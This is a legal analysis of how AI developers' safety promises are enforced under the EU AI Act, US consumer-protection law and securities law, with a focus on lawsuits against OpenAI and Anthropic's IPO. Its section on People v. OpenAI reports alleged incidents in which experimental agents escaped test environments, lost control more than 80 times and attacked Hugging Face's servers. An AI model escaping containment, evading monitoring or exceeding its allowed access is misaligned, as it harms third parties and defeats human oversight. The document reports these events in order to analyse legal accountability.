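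The Commission no longer has this power. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the AI Act, replaced Article 56(6) with a version that omits it. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission must still assess whether codes cover Articles 53 and 55 and publish the result.

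The practical loss is probably small. The Act never defined general validity, and in the EU's data protection law, which uses the same phrase, it extends a code's geographical reach without forcing anyone to join. The Commission also keeps a stronger power under another paragraph of Article 56. If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission can impose common rules by implementing act, and these would apply even to companies that never signed a code.

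### Two companies under investigation

Suppose the Commission suspects that OpenAI, which signed the code, and Meta, which did not, both did too little to stop their models from attacking third parties' computers. Suppose also that both models carry systemic risk and are on the EU market.

The Commission would probably start by requesting documents under Article 91. OpenAI could answer with its framework, its report on the model and records showing that it did what they describe. Meta would have to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", in the words of activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. It could submit its own safety framework, but it would have to explain for each duty why its measures were sufficient, and it could not rely on a text that the Commission had already judged adequate.

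Meta would have more freedom to choose its methods, though perhaps not much more. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes that the AI Office now expects providers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". The Act itself requires compliance with Articles 53 and 55, not with the code's chapters. If officials judge every provider against the code, a company that refuses to sign would still have to do most of the work the code requires.

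The Commission could then test the models itself. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand at least as much access to source code and model weights as the company's own employees have, and it can make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the inspectors did. The same powers apply to both companies.

Now suppose OpenAI had promised in its framework to have outsiders test the model and had not done so. Breaking the code is not itself an offence under the AI Act. OpenAI could still argue that it met Article 55 by other means, but it would have lost its easiest proof, and the Commission would hold a document in which the company had set out what it considered necessary. Meta might have done no outside testing either, without leaving a broken promise on file. Signing therefore helps companies that follow the code and may hurt those that sign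 and then neglect it. (A company that falsely advertises its compliance may also break EU consumer law.)

### Fines

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The 3% figure is higher for providers with turnover above €500 million. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for one violation.

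The Commission can fine a provider if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently breached its duties under the Act, gave false or incomplete information, refused access to a model or failed to carry out a measure the Commission requested. It can therefore fine a provider for a misleading answer even if the model turns out to be safe.

When the Commission sets the amount of a fine, it must take into account commitments made in a code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect smaller fines and less scrutiny. That makes sense for a company that tried to keep its commitments and fell short, but Article 101 does not guarantee a smaller fine. A signatory that ignored the code would have trouble claiming that it did not know what good practice was, which would make negligence easier to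 prove.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The Commission generally has five years after the conduct to impose the fine. Each new step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the matter spends in court. The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

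### How an offer becomes an order

A company can also try to end an investigation by promising specific measures. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before requesting any measures. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding by formal decision and declare the matter closed.

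OpenAI might offer, for example, to test its models' hacking skills only on machines with no internet connection. That would be a voluntary pledge if it appeared only in a blog post, but a Commission decision could make it legally binding. Meta could make such an offer too, because Article 93 applies whether or not a company has signed the code.

The rules should be clearer about what happens if the company then breaks its binding commitment. The implementing regulation allows the Commission to reopen the case, but Article 101 does not list such a breach as a separate ground for a fine. The Commission could still argue that the breach infringes the Act or amounts to failing to carry out a requested measure.

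The Digital Omnibus makes the law on company commitments much clearer for AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, than for the models they are built on. It gives the AI Office sole responsibility for many systems whose developer also made the underlying model. As with models, the AI Office can make the commitments a company offers binding. For these systems, the Omnibus expressly allows it to fine a company for breaking a commitment and to add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies. The Omnibus did not add the same rule to Articles 93 and 101, which apply to models.

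If a company offers nothing, the Commission can ask it to mitigate the risk, provided that an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In an emergency, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it provisionally finds that the company has broken the law. A company might challenge this emergency power in court because it comes from the implementing regulation, and the AI Act authorised the Commission only to set out detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards.

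### The Commission's first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler. More than 30 providers received them. One set of questions covered the safety of the most advanced models. Another covered copyright and transparency and was aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published training-data summaries, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

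The Commission's tone hardened after the summer's hacking incidents. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned model recalls as a last resort (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

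The Commission may have a stronger legal case than California, whose reporting rules largely did not cover the Hugging Face attack. Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. But the duty applies only to providers of models on the EU market, so a company could argue that it does not cover an unreleased research model.

The Commission has so far asked questions, but as of early December it does not appear to have fined any provider, made any commitment binding or restricted any model under these rules. An open letter from three civil society groups, summarised by Uuk, urged EU leaders to ensure that it goes further, through evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. The groups also want the EU to be able to verify what companies tell it, since the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations. The same criticism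 fairly applies to the code, because companies write their own frameworks and model reports, and the Commission learns whether these are true only if it uses its power to inspect.

### When private standards become EU law

EU courts have already decided, in leading cases about gravel and toys, what legal status a voluntary text has when private experts write it and legislation gives it legal effects.

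In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), an Irish builder sued its supplier, Irish Asphalt, for breach of contract. Crushed stone from Irish Asphalt, used under a youth centre in Dublin, contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the building. The dispute involved a harmonised standard for such stone, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it had the power to interpret a standard written by a private body.

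The Court ruled in 2016 that it did, because the standard was "part of EU law". The Commission had requested the standard and supervised its development, and EU legislation set the requirements it had to serve. The standard took legal effect once the Commission published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Products that met the standard were then presumed to meet those requirements.

The Court of Justice went further in *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P) in 2024. Two non-profits had asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' copyright and commercial interests, and the General Court upheld the refusal. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the refusal. It held that people must be able to read standards that form part of EU law, because otherwise they cannot know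 whether a product meets the legal requirements. The presumption gave the standards legal effects, even though companies were formally free to ignore them.

This reasoning arguably extends to the code of practice. The AI Act provides for codes, the AI Office organised the drafting, and the Commission officially assessed the result against Articles 53 and 55. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply with the Act by other means, and commitments under the code affect fines. The Commission also reads the code much as a lawyer reads legislation. In its report on Commitment 8, it examines the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the rule's purpose.

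The case against is stronger, in my reading of the two judgments, because both relied most on a presumption of conformity, which the code does not create.

An implementing act giving the code general validity might have narrowed the gap, but the Commission never adopted one, and the Omnibus has removed the option. A court would probably treat the code as official guidance for interpreting Article 55, but not as part of EU law.

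A company's own safety framework is further still from that status. The Commission does not request its specific wording or publish a reference to it, and the framework applies to only one company. A promise in the framework becomes binding under the AI Act if the company offers it as a commitment and the Commission accepts the offer by decision.

Even a ruling that the code is EU law might give little help to someone harmed by a model. In *James Elliott* the Court also held that the standard did not bind the Irish court when it decided whether the supplier had broken its contract. An injured person would more likely rely on national law or the EU's Product Liability Directive.

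The Court of Justice may interpret the code without settling its legal status. If a signatory appeals a fine from the Commission, the judges will have to decide what the company's commitments under the code required before they can take them into account when reviewing the fine.

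## Safety statements as consumer deception

Consumer protection law is much older than AI laws such as SB 53 and the AI Act, and it covers almost anything a company tells potential customers. Statements in a safety framework, a system card, a blog post or an interview with the chief executive can all be deceptive, and it usually does not matter whether the company had to publish them.

### The federal and Californian tests

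Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce but does not define deception. The FTC supplied a definition in a 1983 policy statement, which courts have broadly followed. It has three parts:

1. The company made a statement, left something out or did something that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. The consumers in question were acting reasonably in the circumstances.
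3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers bought or did.

The FTC need not prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. It judges the overall impression a statement gives, so small print may not correct a misleading headline. It also presumes that express claims are material, on the theory that companies make them to influence customers.

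The FTC's remedies are weak. It generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away its quickest way to win refunds in federal court. A first case therefore often ends with an order not to mislead people again.

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and each of the three words is a separate ground for a claim. An "unlawful" practice breaks some other law. "Unfair" is vaguer, and courts have disagreed about how to test for it. A practice can be "fraudulent" without involving a lie, as long as it is likely to deceive members of the public. In *Lavie v. Procter & Gamble* (2003), a California appeals court explained that it must be likely to deceive a significant portion of reasonable consumers, rather than a few careless ones.

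California's Attorney General can sue under the UCL without proving that anybody relied on the statement or suffered a loss. Since 2004, private claimants have had to show that they lost money or property through the practice. Only public prosecutors can obtain civil penalties, which are at most $2,500 per violation but can add up to a large sum if a court counts every misleading communication separately. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld a judgment of about $302 million under the UCL and a companion false advertising law for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

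### How privacy policies became enforceable

In the 1990s no general federal law required American websites to have a privacy policy, but many companies wrote one to reassure their customers. The FTC had no general privacy statute to enforce, so it argued that companies deceived their users when they broke their own policies.

The FTC's first internet privacy case was against GeoCities, which hosted free home pages. GeoCities told new members that it would not share certain optional answers from its sign-up form, such as income and occupation, without their permission. In 1998 the FTC alleged that GeoCities had disclosed these answers to outside companies, which used them for targeted advertising. GeoCities settled without admitting it had broken the law. It paid no fine, but agreed not to misrepresent how it used personal information and to post a clear privacy notice.

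The FTC has since brought many similar cases, and nearly all have ended in consent orders, settlements that bind the company from then on. These cases have made privacy policies enforceable in practice, but because so many settled, there are few court rulings on the theory's limits.

After the White House commitments of 2023, lawyers argued that breaking a voluntary AI pledge could also be consumer deception. The developer publishes a promise that no law requires, about something its customers cannot check, and benefits from their trust. In January 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies that they could be liable for breaking their privacy and confidentiality commitments to customers. The staff used the same reasoning, though their warning did not cover promises about bioweapons or escaped agents.

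The analogy with GeoCities is weak in one respect, because GeoCities made its promise to the people whose data it held, while a safety framework mostly protects people who aren't the developer's customers. Someone who pays for a chatbot is no more exposed to an AI-assisted attack on a power grid than a neighbour who doesn't. A regulator therefore has to explain why the promise mattered to customers.

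### People v. OpenAI

California is trying to apply deception law to statements about how a developer tests its models. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed *People v. OpenAI* in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it oversees. The case has just begun, and Bonta pleads the facts "on information and belief", meaning he has grounds to think them true but has not yet had to prove them.

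The suit arises from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents running on experimental OpenAI models. Bonta alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and Hugging Face's security team then spent two weeks repairing the damage. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. In a report on 26 August, it acknowledged that the agents had gained full administrative access to one server and reached a limited amount of private data, according to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026). OpenAI said the attack had not compromised its own customers' data.

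The attack matters to the deception claim mainly as evidence. Bonta has to show that OpenAI misled people about its precautions, and he could in principle have shown that even if no agent had ever escaped.

The opening pages of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, contrast OpenAI's general assurances with its alleged conduct. Arntz's *OpenAI lost control of AI agents over 80 times, California alleges* (2026) and Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) give more detail on the monitoring promise.

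| What OpenAI assured the public, in Bonta's account | What he alleges it did |
|---|---|
| It tested experimental models "under strict control and with constant oversight" | It ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face |
| It had continuous, robust monitoring, which its Preparedness Framework calls for | It did not monitor the models' reasoning live in the relevant training and evaluation environments |
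| Its testing environments were secure enough to stop models from breaking out | It used a "flawed and exploitable" environment and lost control of agents more than 80 times |
| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately omitted or removed, during experiments, protections that its released models have |

The monitoring allegation looks the most dangerous for OpenAI because its own records should show whether a system was checking the models' reasoning as they worked. The allegation about removed safeguards is weaker. OpenAI says it reduced them to measure the models' hacking ability, which is a recognised reason for testing a model without its usual restraints. According to Arntz's summary, Bonta responds that OpenAI should then have strengthened the surrounding containment.

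Bonta alleges that OpenAI gave his office the figure of 80. It counts episodes in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing, which were not necessarily successful attacks on outsiders. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of them when the state sued. The gap could support a claim of deception by omission if OpenAI had given the impression that its public account was complete.

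OpenAI may be able to defend itself with the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, in which it had already acknowledged in February that it monitored internal use after the fact. A reader who knew this would have been less likely to believe that oversight was constant and live. But few customers read system cards, and the passage was about internal use of a finished model, whereas Bonta's allegation concerns training and evaluation.

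### The claims, and the absence of SB 53

Bonta brings claims under the UCL and for public nuisance, a tort that lets a government stop conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares. He argues that unsafe testing threatens everyone who uses a computer connected to the internet. The nuisance claim does not depend on anything OpenAI said, so a judge could reject the deception theory and still order changes to OpenAI's testing.

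The first page of the complaint cites the UCL and the Civil Code's nuisance provisions but not SB 53, and the published accounts of the suit do not mention a claim under that Act. Bonta alleges that OpenAI never built the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework and, more generally, that it failed to follow its internal policies. He is using the framework as evidence of what OpenAI told the public and what it knew it should do.

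Bonta has not explained why he chose the UCL over SB 53, but the UCL has some advantages for him. Its fraud test lacks SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It also avoids the dispute over which document is OpenAI's official framework, because a misleading blog post is enough. Most of SB 53's incident-reporting rules did not cover the Hugging Face attack. Bonta could still ask to add an SB 53 claim later, or cite a breach of SB 53 as an "unlawful" practice under the UCL.

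He gives up SB 53's higher maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. He instead seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation under the UCL, so a defendant's penalties would reach $1 million only after 400 violations. If a court counted only 80 losses of control, each defendant would pay at most $200,000. If it counted misleading communications, as the court did in the Johnson & Johnson case, the total could be far larger.

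The state also wants an injunction requiring safer testing, an order to end the alleged nuisance, and disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up its profits from the challenged practices. For a company of OpenAI's size, an injunction that lets a court supervise how it tests models might matter more than the penalties.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who argued that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published since the attack, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for recognising when agents act against the company's instructions or goals.

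These points do not directly answer the deception claim. If OpenAI told people it monitored its models constantly and did not, the statement was misleading even if its competitors had the same problem. Improvements since July could affect whether a court needs to issue an injunction, but they do not make an earlier statement true.

OpenAI and the state also disagree about how well the company cooperated with the investigation. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Pusateri said that OpenAI had engaged "constructively" with the Attorney General's office and would continue to. If the claims get past a motion to dismiss, the state can also seek the records through discovery. The court does not appear to have issued any ruling in the case by early December.

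Four days before California's claim, four non-profits sued OpenAI and four other developers under the same statute, the UCL, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

### Florida, the multistate letter and the FTC

Florida sued OpenAI first, on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. Its case is about ChatGPT, a consumer product. Attorney General James Uthmeier accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the complaint cites the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who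 had long conversations with ChatGPT, and the accused Florida State University gunman's alleged use of it.

Florida's suit has ten counts, including deceptive practices, fraudulent misrepresentation, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. It names five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's maximum, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). These too are allegations, and no court appears to have ruled on them.

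Florida should find it easier than California to show that the statements mattered to consumers. A parent deciding whether to let a child use a chatbot cares whether it is safe for children. California has to show why experiments that consumers never saw, on models they could not use, mattered to them. California's advantage is that the monitoring promise is more specific than a general assurance of safety.

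The two states have the same problem with proof. The Florida Attorney General's Office pleads OpenAI's public statements from personal knowledge and everything else on information and belief. A company's statements are public, but the state needs the company's own files to show that it acted differently. Boone reports that by mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot.

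In August 2026, 15 states took the milder step of writing to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. They asserted that OpenAI's conduct might have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" the experimental model, although OpenAI was still testing it. The difference matters legally because consumer law applies most easily when a company has offered people a product. The letter demanded information and action, so the states did not have to specify which statement had misled whom.

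The FTC has used its powers to demand information from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The best-documented demand went to OpenAI in 2023, in an investigation of whether ChatGPT had broken consumer protection laws by endangering people's reputations and data. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms* lists what the agency wanted, including:

- every advertisement or public statement about what the products could do and how accurate they were
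- everything OpenAI had told people about the products' limitations and risks
- documents on how well consumers understood the products.

An investigator would need much the same material to build a case about a safety framework. The first two items show what the company said, and the third could help show how consumers understood it. But a demand for documents is not an accusation or a finding. The investigation was still open in September 2025 (Claims Journal, 2025), and the FTC does not appear to have brought a case as a result. The states have moved faster and can win penalties for a first offence.

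### Puffery

OpenAI has not yet set out its defence in court, but some of its likely arguments are familiar from other consumer cases, most obviously that its assurances were puffery.

In *Consumer Advocates v. EchoStar* (2003), a California appeals court distinguished boasts from statements of fact in a satellite television company's advertising. It treated "crystal clear" pictures as a boast because nobody could measure the claim. The promises of 50 channels and a seven-day programme guide were statements of fact, since a customer could check both.

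"Appropriate safeguards" is close to the crystal-clear picture. Engineers can reasonably disagree about what is appropriate, and OpenAI had some safeguards. "Continuous" monitoring is more like the number of channels, because monitoring either runs all the time or doesn't. "Constant oversight" falls in between. OpenAI could call it a loose description of careful work, and Bonta could reply that people take "constant" to mean someone or something is always watching.

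A court would read the words in context, which probably helps the state. OpenAI writes about safety in technical documents full of thresholds and test results, where readers are more likely to take a claim literally than in a television advertisement. But the puffery rule, like SB 53, rewards companies that keep their language vague.

### Promises that were sincere when made

OpenAI could also argue that it meant to keep its promises but fell short. That is a serious defence in an ordinary fraud case, which depends on what the company intended when it made the promises.

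Good faith is a weaker defense in consumer law, where neither the FTC nor the California Attorney General has to prove intent. Regulators also tend to treat a published policy as a description of what the company does now. If a company states on its website that it monitors its models continuously, the statement is false on any day the company doesn't, even if it was sincere when written.

The defence still applies to statements that are really about the future. If a developer announces that it plans to hire an outside auditor next year and then runs out of money, it has broken a promise but probably has not deceived anyone. If it learns in March that it cannot keep the promise but goes on advertising it until December, the later advertisements are hard to defend. Bonta need not prove intent, but his allegation that OpenAI carried on testing despite repeated warning signs still helps him,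 because it suggests that the company had reason to correct its public statements before July.

A company can change its policy openly, but cannot use the new version to excuse earlier conduct. The FTC alleged in 2004 that Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, rented out customers' information in violation of its privacy policy and later rewrote the policy to allow it. Gateway settled. The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer that rewrites its safety framework.

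### Whether consumers care

Materiality may be the hardest part of California's deception claim to prove. People choose a chatbot for its price, its abilities and perhaps its handling of their data. OpenAI could argue that hardly anyone subscribes to ChatGPT because of how the company supervises experiments, and that the attack did not affect its customers' data.

*Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011) is a good precedent for the state. Buyers of locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." sued under the UCL because the locks contained foreign parts or involved foreign labour. The locks worked properly, but the California Supreme Court, ruling only on the pleadings, let the buyers pursue their claims. It reasoned that many people care where and how a company makes a product, even when they cannot detect any difference in the product itself.

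By the same reasoning, customers might care whether a developer can control its experiments. Businesses also have a more practical reason to care, because a firm that gives an OpenAI agent access to its email and files would want to know how well OpenAI restrains agents in general. OpenAI's best reply is that the escaped models were experimental and ran with reduced safeguards, so their behaviour is weak evidence about the product the firm bought.

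The state could test this with surveys, or with OpenAI's own research on why customers trust it. If OpenAI's sales staff used its safety record to win business customers, that would be better evidence than any survey.

### Free speech

The First Amendment protects false statements in many settings, but it does not protect misleading commercial speech, as the Supreme Court held in *Central Hudson* (1980). OpenAI would therefore want a court to classify its safety documents as contributions to public debate, which a state has much less power to punish. The clearest case of commercial speech is an advertisement that proposes a sale, whereas a safety framework lists no price and some of its readers will never buy anything from the company.

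The leading California case is *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had denied, in press releases and in letters to newspapers and university officials, that workers in its suppliers' factories suffered abuse. Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued under the UCL and alleged that the denials were false. Nike replied that it was taking part in a public argument about globalisation. By four votes to three, the state's Supreme Court sided with Kasky. It looked at three things:

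- who was speaking, which was a company that sold goods
- who the audience was, which included likely customers
- what the statements were about, which was Nike's own business operations.

The court did not decide whether Nike had told the truth, and the parties later settled.

OpenAI's statements about its own monitoring fit this test fairly well. The company sells the products, its customers are among the readers of those statements, and it knows more about its own laboratory than anyone else does. A system card published with a new model fits even better because it describes a product customers can buy that day.

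A framework's description of current safeguards looks like commercial speech, but its arguments about which future abilities would be dangerous, or how governments should respond, look like ordinary debate. A court could assess the document sentence by sentence. OpenAI could also argue that its framework is less like marketing now that SB 53 requires it to publish one. That argument would not cover blog posts and interviews, and it is weak for the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI first published before the law existed.

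*Kasky* binds California's lower courts, and Bonta sued in one of them. Florida courts can adopt a narrower definition of commercial speech. Uthmeier may not need a broad one, since he accuses OpenAI of marketing a product deceptively.

### The EU rule on broken codes

EU law deals with some of these problems more directly. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 protects consumers against misleading traders, and Article 6(2)(b) covers a trader that breaks a code of conduct. Under that rule a practice is misleading if:

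1. the trader has undertaken to be bound by the code and has not complied with one of its commitments
2. the commitment is "not aspirational but is firm and is capable of being verified"
3. the trader indicates in a commercial practice, such as an advertisement, that it is bound by the code
4. the practice is likely to make the average consumer take a decision about a product that they would not otherwise have taken.

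The second condition serves the same function as the American puffery rule. Under the third, signing a code without publicizing it is not enough for liability. Bad faith is not required, so a sincere signatory that fails to comply can still be liable. The fourth condition does not resolve the materiality problem.

The AI Act's code of practice probably counts as a code of conduct under the directive, which defines one as a set of rules that the law does not impose. Suppose a signatory tells consumers on its website that it follows the code, then takes three weeks to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The code's five-day deadline for a first report is firm and easy to verify. The promise to encourage a "healthy risk culture" would fail the second condition.

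The directive also bans some claims without requiring proof that they affect consumers, including false claims to have signed a code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it would run a risk if it advertised itself as a signatory of the whole code. Any of the small organisations that disappeared from the Commission's list in 2026 would run the same risk if it still describes itself as a signatory.

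A developer's own safety framework probably falls outside the directive's provision on codes, because that provision is meant for rules that several traders agree to follow. The general ban on misleading statements in Article 6(1) would apply instead, and a consumer authority would have to show that the company's description of its practices was false or likely to deceive.

National authorities enforce the directive, and consumers harmed by a breach must have access to remedies such as compensation. When authorities from several countries act together against a widespread infringement, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the trader's annual turnover in those countries. No national authority appears to have used the rule against a signatory of the AI code yet. The directive protects only consumers, so a business that relied on a developer's claim to follow the code would have to seek a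 remedy under its contract or national law.

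## Safety statements to investors

Shareholders have good reason to care how a developer supervises its experiments, even if customers don't. An escaped agent can lead to lawsuits, fines and lost contracts, which lower the value of the developer's shares. An investor can therefore show more easily than a consumer that a safety statement mattered, and the sums at stake are much larger.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A US company must file a registration statement before it sells shares to the public. The statement's main part is the prospectus, which investors receive. Anthropic published the full statement in October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company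 raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion that SpaceX, the owner of xAI, had raised in June.

### Why a share offering changes the stakes

The SEC's Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, applies to private companies too. It covers any sale of shares, including the private sales through which AI developers raised money for years. A company that holds an initial public offering (IPO) also becomes subject to Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which is much stricter but covers only registration statements.

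| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Any statement connected with buying or selling shares, including a blog post that reaches the market | The registration statement, as it stood when it took effect |
| What was wrong | A false statement of material fact, or a half-truth | The same, or leaving out a material fact that the rules required |
| Intent | The investor must prove that the defendant knew or was reckless | The investor need not prove any |
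| Reliance | Required, though courts often presume it for widely traded shares | Usually not required |
| Loss | The investor must prove that the falsehood caused it | A formula sets it, and defendants can reduce it by proving other causes |
| Who can sue | People who bought or sold shares | People who can trace their shares to that registration statement |
| Who is liable | Whoever made the statement | The company, its directors, the executives who signed and the underwriters |

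Suppose a company writes that it found no sign of its models trying to evade oversight, but one of its engineers had found one and never told the lawyers. An investor would struggle to sue under Rule 10b-5, because the complaint must set out facts that make guilty knowledge at least as likely as an innocent mistake. The investor usually has to do this without discovery, which federal law suspends until the judge rules on a motion to dismiss. Under Section 11, the company is liable for a material mistake even if it was innocent.

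Directors and underwriters have a defence if they investigated reasonably and believed the statement, which gives them a reason to check what a company writes about safety. The company itself has no such defence. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 22 banks were selling Anthropic's shares, and those banks could not simply rely on the company's own account.

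Investors need not have read the filing. This matters because few individual investors will have read all of its about 300 pages, and *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for individuals.

Section 11 covers a registration statement that describes the company's safety framework wrongly or says the company followed the framework when it did not. Mentioning the framework does not by itself make it part of the registration statement.

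### The safe harbour and its exception for IPOs

A safe harbour is a rule that shields a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. In 1995 Congress created one for forward-looking statements, such as plans and forecasts. A listed company is generally safe from private lawsuits over a forecast if it attached meaningful warnings, or if the investor cannot prove that the company knew the forecast was false.

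The statutory safe harbour expressly excludes statements made in connection with an IPO. The usual explanation is that a company selling shares to the public for the first time has no past forecasts for investors to judge and is strongly tempted to exaggerate. So Anthropic cannot use the safe harbour for the plans in its registration statement, though it may be able to use it for similar plans in later annual reports.

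The exclusion does not give investors a legal claim over every failed plan. Under an older, judge-made doctrine, specific warnings can still make a forecast too uncertain to mislead anyone. The Supreme Court also held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not false merely because it proves wrong. But it can mislead if the company omits facts that undercut the basis a reader would assume it had for that opinion. A company that writes "we believe our safeguards are adequate" without having tested them could be liable even if it believed the statement.

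### Codes of conduct held too vague

Courts have often refused to treat a code of conduct as a promise to investors. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), a pension fund sued after HP's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned over violations of the company's ethics code. The fund argued that HP had misled investors by promoting the code while Hurd was breaking it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal. It called such codes "inherently aspirational" because they describe how people should behave and do not assert that everyone does. It added that SEC rules effectively require companies to publish a code, so holding them liable for each breach would punish them for having one.

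An AI developer could make the same argument about a safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish. But the comparison is imperfect, because the Act also requires the developer to follow the framework, and much of a framework concerns tests and safeguards rather than good character.

In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors sued a health insurer that had told them it had policies and procedures for complying with the rules of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Regulators then found serious failures and barred Cigna from enrolling new customers in some plans. The Second Circuit, the appeals court in New York, upheld the dismissal of the investors' suit. It found the statements too generic for investors to rely on, and called those in Cigna's ethics code a "textbook example" of puffery. The law treats puffery in investor suits much as it does in consumer cases.

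The same court had reached the opposite result in *Meyer v. JinkoSolar* (2014), whose facts are closer to those of AI safety. JinkoSolar, a Chinese maker of solar panels, described its pollution equipment in its prospectus and said that monitoring teams were on duty 24 hours a day. Investors alleged that the company already knew these measures were failing. The court let their suit proceed, including claims under Section 11, because a detailed description of safeguards implies that they are more or less working. An AI developer's statement that it monitors every agent around the clock resembles JinkoSolar's statements, while a general reference to "robust" oversight resembles Cigna's.

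### A risk that had already happened

Warnings can also mislead investors. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that people could gain improper access to its users' data and that this could harm its business. Shareholders alleged that Facebook had known for more than a year that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misused such data. In *In re Facebook* (2023), the Ninth Circuit held that the shareholders had adequately alleged a false statement, because Facebook had presented improper access as hypothetical when it had already occurred. The court reached this conclusion even though the harm to Facebook's business came later.

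The Supreme Court agreed to review this ruling on the pleadings and heard argument, but dismissed the appeal in November 2024 without deciding it. The ruling therefore still binds federal courts in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are headquartered. In 2019, Facebook separately paid $100 million to settle SEC charges over the same kind of disclosure, without admitting or denying the charges.

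### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic's risk factors, the part of the filing that lists what could go wrong, are unusually long and stark. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and adds that people "within our organization" share this concern. The State of AI, an industry news site, argued that such warnings had few consequences for Anthropic until a prospectus turned them into legal representations. That is true, but the warnings mostly protect the company, because an investor can hardly claim damages for having been warned too strongly. The company faces more legal risk from reassurances, and from warnings that are too mild given what it already knows.

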